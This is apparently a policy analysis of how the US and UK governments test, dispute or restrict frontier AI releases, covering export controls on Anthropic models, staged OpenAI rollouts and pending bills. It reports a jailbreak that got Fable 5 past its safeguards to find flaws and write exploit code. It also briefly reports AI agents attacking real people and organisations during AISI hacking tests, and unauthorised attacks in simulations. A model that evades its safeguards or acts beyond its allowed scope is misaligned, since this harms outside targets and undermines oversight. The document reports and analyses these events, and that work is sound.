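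The test gives the government a threshold that doesn't depend on any developer's policy, which the institutes lacked when they published their 2024 reports. But it covers only hacking, so it can't be used to check a claim that a model couldn't help someone make a biological weapon. The threshold is also classified, so outsiders can't compare it with a developer's own, such as OpenAI's Critical level. The developer has no clear right to see its model's result, because officials share assessments "as appropriate".

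Trump did not mention CAISI in the order. The lead departments must consult several officials about the scheme as a whole, including the commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST. Nobody from the Commerce Department is on the list of people the NSA director must consult about the threshold.

Under the voluntary scheme, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building counts as covered. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" to get the model early. An earlier outline of the order had a 90-day window, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Trump postponed the signing after companies complained of overregulation.

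Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", though news reports often describe them as coming before public release. If a company releases the model to a small group of partners first and to everyone a month later, the government could have it for two months before the public does. The order is less clear about a model that goes straight to the public.

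Trump also included a clause stating that nothing in this part of the order authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. But another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that the promise does not address export controls. The firm considers a covered frontier model a strong candidate for further regulation. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a developer who believed the scheme had become compulsory in practice would have to sue under some other law.

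### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity.

At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed it, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). It was an "is-informed" letter, which the department uses to tell a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States, could use either model.

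Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The company said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

A government official told Axios that the administration had first tried informally to get Anthropic to pause the release, but failed, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

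### Who found the weakness, and had CAISI tested the models?

Researchers at Amazon found the weakness. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the researchers' prompts got past Fable 5's safeguards and led the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

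Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, reviewed the research. She told the Washington Examiner (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*) that the researchers had worked with publicly known flaws and others they had planted themselves.

Government staff had tested Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but the public accounts don't establish that they came from CAISI. Anthropic said in its June statement that "the US government", AISI, private testers and its own teams had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards in the preceding weeks. None of them had found a universal jailbreak. On 30 June Anthropic added that CAISI had tested both the original safeguards and an improved version, but it didn't say when. CAISI was probably the American tester before launch, since it had an agreement with Anthropic for this kind of work, but it may have examined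 the original safeguards only after the letter.

CEPA, a think tank, says the government had "reviewed and cleared" Fable 5 before launch. Anthropic's account supports the claim that the government reviewed the model, but whether the government cleared it is more doubtful, because CAISI's agreements are not known to involve approving models for release.

CAISI may also have contributed to the decision to impose the controls. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, answered questions about the letter at a House hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would not confirm or deny a story that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said assessment was the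 job of CAISI, another part of the department.

The only public description of CAISI's opinion comes from Anthropic, which said the centre's researchers agreed that the old and new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". That is hard to reconcile with an emergency order, but CAISI could have thought that the safeguards were strong and that the model's capabilities were still too dangerous to risk even a small gap. The official who spoke to Axios gave a similar reason, saying that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security defences. Without CAISI's assessment, outsiders can't tell whether it supported the order.

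### What each side said

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, compares Anthropic's account with one from David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had shown officials a serious way around the model's safeguards that made a "cyber weapon" usable. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reports a similar complaint from a senior official, who blamed Anthropic's "recklessness".

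Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. It later repeated Amazon's tasks with other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration attack. Anthropic also argued that no developer can currently prevent every jailbreak, and that recalling a model whenever someone found a narrow one would essentially stop new releases across the industry.

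Anthropic has the better case on what Amazon's research showed. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Moussouris thought the research was narrow, and that Alex Stamos, a Stanford cybersecurity expert who reviewed an analysis of it, found no risk beyond those that other public models pose. AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, which also supports the argument about a general standard.

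But Amazon's research is weak evidence about the worst the jailbreak could have done. A test on known and planted flaws can't show what the same prompts would have found in important software that nobody had checked. Fable 5's underlying model was much better at that kind of work than the older models in Anthropic's comparison. Officials may have had this in mind or had secret evidence, but they have not published a technical case.

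The disagreement over whether Anthropic refused to fix the problem is harder to judge. Anthropic does not address that accusation in its statements of 12 and 30 June.

Some observers suspected a political motive. Anthropic was already in court against the Pentagon, and the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on rival models with comparable hacking ability. But hostility towards Anthropic can't fully explain what happened that month, because officials asked OpenAI to restrict its new model two weeks later.

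### Does using a model count as an export?

Lutnick's letter cited two legal provisions. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, in the department's export regulations, lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia.

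Lawyers doubted that these provisions covered what Lutnick had done. Mayer Brown notes that the department had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use another item, and the letter did not name that item.

A bigger difficulty is that Fable 5 customers never receive the model. They send prompts to Anthropic's computers and get answers back. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

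The government's best reply concerns distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to a huge number of questions. If foreign users could copy much of Fable 5's ability this way, letting them use it would be a little like giving them the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds with a comparison to ordinary software. The department does not treat giving a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable version of a program as an export of its source code, even though a skilled person could sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The essay calls the order's legal backing "novel and uncertain".

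The letter was also unusually broad. The military intelligence regulation applies to particular countries, but Lutnick's order covered every foreign national, including citizens of close allies.

Other lawyers were more sympathetic to the government. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless sets out a reading in which officials acted as the system intends, by stopping a possible export first and settling the technical arguments afterwards. Rozenshtein, writing three days after the letter, thought the legal authority was plausible. He suggested that some of a model's answers could count as controlled technology if they helped someone carry out a cyberattack. Whether that would justify a ban on all foreign use depends on how well the model's safeguards block such answers, so on this theory the legal case would rest partly on the kind of evidence CAISI collects when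 it attacks safeguards.

The critics' argument seems stronger, mainly because the department's own past opinions support it. But a legal power can be effective even if a court might later reject it. Anthropic obeyed within hours, though it publicly called the decision wrong.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer whose employees in Canada could no longer use Fable 5, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. The department lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never decide the question.

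### How the controls ended

On 26 June Lutnick partly relaxed the order. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain* reports that a second letter let named organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5, as well as Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed offline, so Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, but only for customers the government had accepted. According to the broadcaster DW, the government has not explained how it vets these organisations.

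The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocked more harmless programming requests than before.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It said it would provide staff to help the testers and computing power for government research.

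These promises are less voluntary than the 2024 agreement. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, reporting for Reuters, saw a letter in which Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. He reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic therefore has a strong reason to cooperate on its next model, even though no law requires it to submit that model for testing.

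The US government used a legal power to bring about this shutdown, prompted by a private company's research. There is no public evidence that Fable 5 failed a government test. Anthropic's reliance on Amazon for money and computing power may have played some part, but nothing shows that Amazon used it to pressure the company.

Anthropic had no obvious body to appeal to and no published standard to meet. Kessler told the House committee that an is-informed letter does not need the approval of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. Anthropic could have applied for a licence or gone to court, but either could have taken longer than the 18 days it took to negotiate an end to the restriction.

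### GPT-5.6 Sol

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI announced that only a small group of partners would get its new flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and two smaller versions. The company said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities before the launch, and that the government had asked for a limited start.

OpenAI had concluded that Sol was below its own safety policy's Critical level for hacking. It had tested the model on Firefox and on Chromium, the software behind Google's Chrome browser. Sol found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack without human help. OpenAI acknowledged that such tests can't cover every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

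Officials did not publicly dispute any of this. They could ask for a delay without doing so, because a threshold in OpenAI's policy commits only OpenAI. The government can reasonably want to delay a model that falls short of Critical, especially if, as OpenAI said, it is clearly better at hacking than earlier models. The request is therefore not evidence that government testers disagreed with the company. They may have accepted its conclusion and still wanted time for defenders to prepare.

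About 20 customers had approval at the start. OpenAI said it shared names and the government gave feedback, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that officials approved access customer by customer. OpenAI made the model generally available on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

The arrangement was legally voluntary, and OpenAI presented it that way. The company also had its own reasons for caution. It linked the staged release partly to its uncertainty about the model, and it had outside experts keep attacking the safeguards during the preview. But it objected to such a process becoming the "long-term default", arguing that it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems. It accepted the limits because it thought this was the best way to get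 to a wider release within weeks.

That reasoning makes most sense if OpenAI expected a refusal to cause a longer delay. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had discussed the release with Lutnick two days earlier. Lutnick had signed the order against Anthropic less than two weeks before that. A month before the order, people at leading AI companies had described similar motives to Axios, whose *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the companies saw a need to work with the government to avoid "more draconian steps".

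OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public, so a sudden ban on a leading product would have been particularly expensive. Refusing carried an obvious commercial risk, though none of this proves that OpenAI felt threatened. No published test result explains the delay. The most likely explanation is an informal request, with export controls possible if OpenAI refused.

OpenAI could not formally appeal, because the government had not issued an order. It could have declined and released the model, then waited to see what officials did. A customer left off the list was in a worse position, because it had no published criteria to meet and no decision to challenge. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, complained that appointees were deciding "who's in and who's out". Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, called the result an informal licensing regime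 without consistent rules.

### Who chooses the customers?

The White House had tried to influence a customer list before. In the spring, it told Anthropic it opposed giving about 70 more companies access to Mythos Preview, which would have brought the total to roughly 120. It objected because of security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*.

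By July the practice appeared to be spreading. Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that officials were deciding which organisations could use new models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). One source said the government would have to explicitly approve the partners selected for future launches. A source also said that Gold Eagle, a new government programme for finding and fixing software flaws, would put the White House in charge of these approvals.

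A White House official denied that the government approves releases. The official told CNBC that all testing and meetings were voluntary and that decisions about timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

The order supports part of each account. It lets officials help choose trusted partners, but only by working with a developer that has joined the voluntary scheme. It also sets up a clearinghouse for software flaws, but does not mention approving anyone's access to a model. If Gold Eagle decides who gets a model, as CNBC's source said, it has a role that the order did not give the clearinghouse.

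The official described the law accurately but gave a poor account of the previous month's events. OpenAI had said publicly that it limited its launch at the government's request, and Lutnick had decided which organisations could use Mythos 5. The broader claim that every future launch would need approval is less certain because it comes from anonymous sources.

Government control over which customers get a model reduces the harm a dangerous model might do by keeping it from most people, whether or not the developer has described its abilities correctly. Unlike a capability test, though, it does little to establish whether a developer's claim that a model can't do something is true.

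### The August framework and after

*US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the government finished the details of its voluntary hacking tests by 3 August. Officials reviewed the framework with companies at the White House the next day. Because officials did not publish the framework, most of what outsiders know about it comes from people who attended the meetings or heard about them.

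Sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. The classified threshold may supply some of the missing detail. Officials from several offices, rather than a single agency, will carry out the review. During the 30 days, the models will stay in highly secure environments, with limits on which employees can use them and detailed logs of who does.

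Officials also encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form. This should reduce the risk that testers examine a weaker version than the one the public gets, but it leaves less time to fix any problems they find unless the company delays its launch.

Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported, in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, that the framework exempts open models. Axios' sources said the framework explicitly places no restrictions on these models after their release. The exemption has practical reasons, since open models have lagged behind the best closed ones and many of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies that would probably not take part.

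But a check before release matters most for an open model, because nobody can switch it off afterwards the way Anthropic switched off Fable 5.

Neither the voluntary White House accord of 29 September nor an October demand for incident reports gave the government a clear new power to stop a release. Officials can learn from incident reports that a developer has underestimated a model, but usually only after something has gone wrong.

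Forlini (2026) asked in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* how the government would enforce a voluntary process. At the July hearing, a congressman had already questioned whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's process.

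A developer can therefore decline a test without breaking any rule in the order, but it risks an export-control letter like the one Anthropic received. Officials have not said publicly whether a developer that takes part can contest a finding that its model is covered, or what happens if the 30 days end before the developer and the government agree on what the model can do.

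## Can the UK government dispute or delay a release?

The UK government can dispute a developer's conclusion, but no law lets it delay a release because of what a model can do. Neither AISI nor ministers can compel a company to share a model, wait for test results or accept a finding. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies ten gaps in the UK's arrangements for AI safety, including the lack of any power to restrict or halt a model's deployment.

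### What AISI can do instead

AISI has several ways to influence a developer, though none of them obliges the company to act.

| What AISI can do | How it might affect a release | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the developer | The company fixes the problem or waits | The company decides |
| Warn ministers and the National Cyber Security Centre | Ministers press the company, and defenders prepare | Ministers can only ask |
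| Publish its findings | Customers and MPs can question the company's claims | It often comes after release and may cost AISI access |
| Decline to endorse a model | The company cannot cite AISI's approval | AISI does not approve models |
| Tell an allied government | The United States could use its export controls | The decision belongs to Washington |

AISI has had the most success by reporting problems to the developer, which has led to many repairs. But when it found a way past all of GPT-5's safeguards, OpenAI released the model while still working on the fix.

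Warning the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helps British organisations defend their computer systems, can make a release less harmful without delaying it. AISI and the NCSC already work together on using advanced models for cyber defence.

Publishing test findings can embarrass a company, but the findings usually come out too late to affect the launch. AISI reported GPT-6 Astra's unauthorised attacks in simulations more than three weeks after OpenAI published the model's system card.

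A developer loses nothing when AISI declines to endorse its model, because AISI has said since its founding that it will not declare any system safe. But developers do cite AISI's testing as reassurance, as Google did in the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro. AISI could at least say publicly when a company had overstated what a test showed.

Sharing findings with allies, which UK AISI lists among its roles, could be the most powerful option. The US government has already forced two models off the market within days of their launch, and a British finding could in principle prompt a similar order.

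No public account shows that any of these steps has delayed a release. The closest example comes from March 2026, when the minister told Parliament that companies had fixed weaknesses before release. Those fixes may have taken some extra days, but he did not mention a postponed launch. OpenAI held Astra back for several weeks but attributed that decision to its own evaluations. A developer may have quietly moved a launch date after a private warning, and neither side would have had to disclose it.

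### The White House request

Politico reported on 24 September 2026 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until US agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director and reports that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. Sean Cairncross, who heads the office, was reportedly among the officials who stopped CAISI's public reports in June.

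A senior US official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. The official said this was because "they're American companies" and because this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

The second reason is hard to reconcile with earlier practice. AISI had tested Astra before its release that same month and had attacked the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 before the launch in June. The official may have meant only that American agencies always went first. If so, the policy had previously left AISI time to do some testing before launch.

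President Trump objected more broadly, saying that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models, according to a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026).

### Which models went untested?

Claude Mythos 5.1 is the clearest case. Anthropic did not give AISI access to the model, and AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this. Anthropic announced that the model was available only to certain American organisations, so AISI could not test it as an ordinary customer either.

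The evidence is weaker for three models that the companies launched on 22 September. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) identifies them as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. It reports that the request covered them and that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model. Neither company had confirmed this when the article appeared. AISI could still have tested the released versions, but without the reduced-safeguard copies it needs to measure capability properly.

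Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. The White House did not reply to either news organisation. In its announcement of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic said it was working with the US government to give more partners access, in the US and abroad, "as quickly as possible".

Nobody reported that the request was legally binding, but the companies had good reason to comply. Three months earlier, the Commerce Department had taken Anthropic's newest models offline and kept the right to reimpose the restrictions. The UK had no comparable way to pressure the companies. The UK and US institutes had signed an agreement in April 2024 that UK AISI describes as covering joint tests and shared access to models, but it did not keep models coming to the UK.

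### The reversal, and access since

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had changed its mind and that AISI would again have access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The report, summarised in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), credited the change to behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister.

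Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. AISI probably went without some models for longer, because Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 when Politico published its story.

The Reuters story *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), published in The Straits Times, says American developers can now give Britain early access "without running afoul" of the Trump administration. The companies therefore regained permission to share their models but took on no duty to do so. Neither Reuters nor Butcher says whether American agencies still have to finish their own review first. Reuters could not immediately get a comment on the reversal from Trump's representatives, OpenAI or Anthropic.

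It is hard to tell how much testing has resumed. AISI's list of posts up to 26 October includes no evaluation of Mythos 5.1 or the three models launched on 22 September, but two weeks is very little time to test a model and publish the results. In mid-November, Cavanaugh and Camilleri treated access as restored but warned that AISI could no longer take it for granted.

### AISI's own interruption

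AISI had also lost testing time because its agents had targeted real people and organisations during hacking tests in late July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, says investigators had found no resulting real-world harm. Staff ended the runs within an hour of the first alert and cut off internal access to the most capable models.

AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations while it improved its security. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluation work, so some tests may still have been on hold.

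The pause lasted about two months. AISI's riskiest hacking tests were unavailable throughout August, while OpenAI was deciding whether Astra had reached its Critical level. This may explain why the model's system card contains no hacking scores from AISI, though neither organisation is known to have said so. Other work on Astra continued, including AISI's measurements of the model's reasoning and the simulations that AISI reported on 28 September.

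The White House request was already in force by the time AISI could restart most of its tests. From late July until 11 October, AISI was short of either its most demanding hacking tests or early access to new American models, and for part of that time it was short of both.

The incident may also have made it harder to argue for lending AISI unguarded models. However, the US official did not cite it among the reasons for the September request, and several companies had had similar accidents. AISI disclosed what had happened and said it would work with METR on an independent review.

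### The long-promised bill

In its manifesto for the July 2024 election, Labour promised binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful AI models. After winning, it repeated the promise in that month's King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned laws, but the speech did not list a specific AI bill. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that legislation would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, with more independence from ministers.

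*What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025), a January paper about what developers should tell governments, called the bill "forthcoming" and suggested that it might make companies share some information before they began training a model.

*Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, a paper from the Tony Blair Institute think tank, supports an AI bill but points out that experts disagree about which risks are most urgent. They are also unsure what future systems will be able to do and how best to test them, which makes it hard to decide what the law should require. International politics would complicate enforcement, as would the fact that developers know much more about their models than governments do.

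In June 2025 ministers delayed the bill by at least a year and planned a broader one that would also cover copyright. When the MPs published their report on 18 November 2026, the UK still had no legislative framework for frontier AI.

The government's other plans would not fill the gap. In October Narayan was preparing to announce amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would tighten the rules on reporting AI-related security breaches for companies that run critical infrastructure. The amendments would not give AISI the right to see a model before release. Breach reports might eventually show that a developer had underestimated its model, but only after someone had been attacked.

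The most recent pledges appear to be voluntary. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that signed the Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting hosted by King Charles. The signatories promise to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design". LaCasse, writing on 4 December, found it unclear whether the principles are binding.

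At the start of December 2026, more than two years after the first pledge, AISI still had no statutory powers. By convention the government has two months to answer a committee's report, so its reply to the MPs is due in January 2027.

### Legal powers or goodwill?

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argues that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee early access to models, disclosure of incidents, or action when the public and company assessments of a model's safety differ. The September dispute was a clear example of the problem with early access. If AISI found a dangerous ability that a developer had said its model lacked, the developer could currently release the model anyway. The committee thinks a government that answers to Parliament must ultimately decide which risks society should accept.

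The AI Security Institute (AISI) has not asked for such powers. In its post of 12 October, it said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" and would work with developers on best practice that could later inform formal technical standards. Narayan was due to say in a speech the same day that the companies could not be left to regulate themselves.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because AISI was describing its own role, and ministers and Parliament decide whether to legislate. AISI also needs developers' help every week, which gives it a reason not to campaign for power over them.

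The best argument for relying on companies' goodwill is the help they give testers, which in 2025 went well beyond access to the models. A law could require a company to hand over a model by a certain date, but it could not easily make the company's engineers explain how the safeguards work or rebuild part of the system so that testers could examine it. A company that cooperated only because the law required it might do the minimum.

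This argument works better against a power to stop releases than against a basic right of access. A company that feared a veto might well show testers less, but one that only had to provide its model would still have reasons to offer more, since AISI finds weaknesses that the company's staff have missed. A right of access would also avoid most of the drafting problems that the Tony Blair Institute describes, because Parliament would not have to decide in advance which results were unacceptable.

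AISI's pause adds a practical objection to a veto. If every release had needed AISI's approval in August and September, ministers would have had to delay the strongest models for weeks or allow their release without the most important hacking tests.

It is less certain that a right of access would have prevented the September dispute. British law would have required Anthropic and OpenAI to share their models while the US government asked them not to, and the US government could do them far more damage than the UK government could. The committee acknowledges that companies based in the United States and China, outside the UK's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. A British law could set conditions for selling a model in Britain, but Mythos 5.1 was not on sale there.

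Cavanaugh and Camilleri instead conclude from the dispute that AISI should depend less on early access. They want it to support British testing firms, help set the requirements those firms must meet, and do more research on new problems such as how to identify and trace AI agents. That would give the institute useful work if companies withheld their models again, but it would do little to check a developer's claims before release, because a British testing firm would also need the developer's permission to see an unreleased model.

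## What would legal power over releases add?

Members of Congress have proposed three bills that would let the US government block a dangerous AI model. Officials did this without a new law in June 2026 by using export controls against Anthropic, but lawyers doubt that those controls apply to people using a model remotely. Congress could write a law that specifies what officials have to prove, how long they can block a model, and how a developer can challenge the decision.

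### Three bills, an essay and a leaked draft

All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up tests of advanced models and would leave stronger state laws in place, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of these proposals. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026 with four co-sponsors from both parties (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. It sets no binding federal safety standards and leaves testing to private bodies called independent verification organisations.

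Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act in a press release on 3 December. The act would also rely on independent verifiers, but it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Its sponsors, Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, released the text on 2 December. The bill would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

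None of this is close to becoming law. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and members will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that Democrats will control both houses of the next Congress. Their House leader has called AI regulation a top priority, but President Trump could still veto whatever they pass.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes a law with five elements in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside companies, limits on AI systems building their own successors, and control over the pace of development. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei also suggested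 Congress could empower CAISI to decide when a pause is warranted. The plan met a "chilly reception" outside the company, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

Anthropic had already been showing lawmakers a narrower draft bill, which Politico obtained in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

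### One model under six sets of rules

Suppose a developer says its new model can't take over a company's network without human help. The developer's safety policy sets the threshold for this capability at a 10% success rate on a simulated attack, and the model failed all ten of the developer's test runs. A government team with better tools and a larger computing budget then runs the same test ten times, and the model succeeds twice, a rate of 20%.

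| Rules | Who tests | Who could stop the release | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present arrangements | CAISI and other agencies, if the developer agrees | Commerce Department, through export controls | Release, unless officials step in |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verifiers | Commerce secretary | Release |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | The regulator, by withholding approval | Delay |
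| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | Commerce secretary | Delay, if the standard covers this task |
| Amodei's plan | Outside testers and evaluators inside the company | Possibly CAISI | Unclear |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Registered evaluators, whom the company may pay | Commerce Department | Release |

Under present arrangements, CAISI would report the two successes to the developer, which could revise its claim, keep testing, or release the model the next day. Officials could still ask for a delay or send an export-control letter, as they did in June. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. But officials could act without a test result or ignore a worrying one. A second outside opinion may soon be more common, because a White House group called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to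 hire external safety auditors.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the 20% result would matter only if the government thought it serious enough to justify blocking the model, because there is no federal standard for the model to fail. In the July version, the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to deal with an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Two successes against a simulated company are weak evidence of such a risk. That version also allows fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, but disagreeing with the government about a score isn't obviously a violation.

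Under the MONITOR Act, a developer could not release a model until the regulator approved it. The regulator could withhold approval if it wasn't convinced that the model was safe enough, without having to show that the model was dangerous. The developer would then probably have to run more tests or add protections.

Under the SAFE AI Act, the result would depend on how the government wrote its standard. If the standard set a maximum success rate of 10% on this kind of task, the government's finding would be direct evidence of whether the model complied. If the standard instead concerned the danger that remained after safeguards, the developer could accept the 20% figure and argue that its filters would stop attackers. The dispute would also start earlier than under the other bills, because evaluators would test the model before the developer's own staff could use it.

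**Anthropic's proposals.** Under the draft bill, evaluators who found an imminent risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. It would be hard to forecast $1 billion in damage from a one-in-five chance of taking over one company's network, so the release would probably go ahead. Amodei's November plan is broader but less precise. Evaluators inside the company might notice the disagreement sooner. The 60-to-90-day wait could delay the model's use in AI research but would not by itself delay the public release.

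### Who has to prove what?

After ten attempts each, neither the government nor the developer can prove its case. A model with a true success rate of exactly 10%, the threshold, would succeed at least twice in ten attempts about 26% of the time and fail all ten about 35% of the time, so neither side's result shows whether the tested model's rate is above or below the threshold.

Whoever has the burden of proof will therefore lose. Licensing normally puts that burden on the applicant, which would favour caution under MONITOR, while a power to block normally puts it on officials, which would favour release under FRONTIER. SAFE seems to put some of the burden on each side. Maloy said that companies should be able to "show they've done their homework" before wide use, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*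 (2026). But for an emergency order, officials would presumably have to show what Jacobs called "a serious and immediate danger".

More attempts would make the burden of proof much less important. If the government team ran 100 attempts and 20 succeeded, chance would be a poor explanation, because a model with a true success rate of 10% would do that well only about 0.2% of the time. The developer could still argue that the simulation was too easy. Another 90 attempts would cost less than $8,000, based on the cost of about $85 for a full attempt at AISI's simulated company attack with Claude Opus. Testers are more likely to run out of time than money, so a guaranteed period of access could be about as useful to them as a veto.

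Whether a model crosses a threshold can also depend on how the threshold is worded. A 20% success rate suggests that the model can't do the task *reliably*, but the model clearly *can* do it, since an attacker who could make ten independent attempts would have about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. A developer and a government could therefore agree on every number and still disagree about whether the model has the claimed capability.

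### Time limits and appeals

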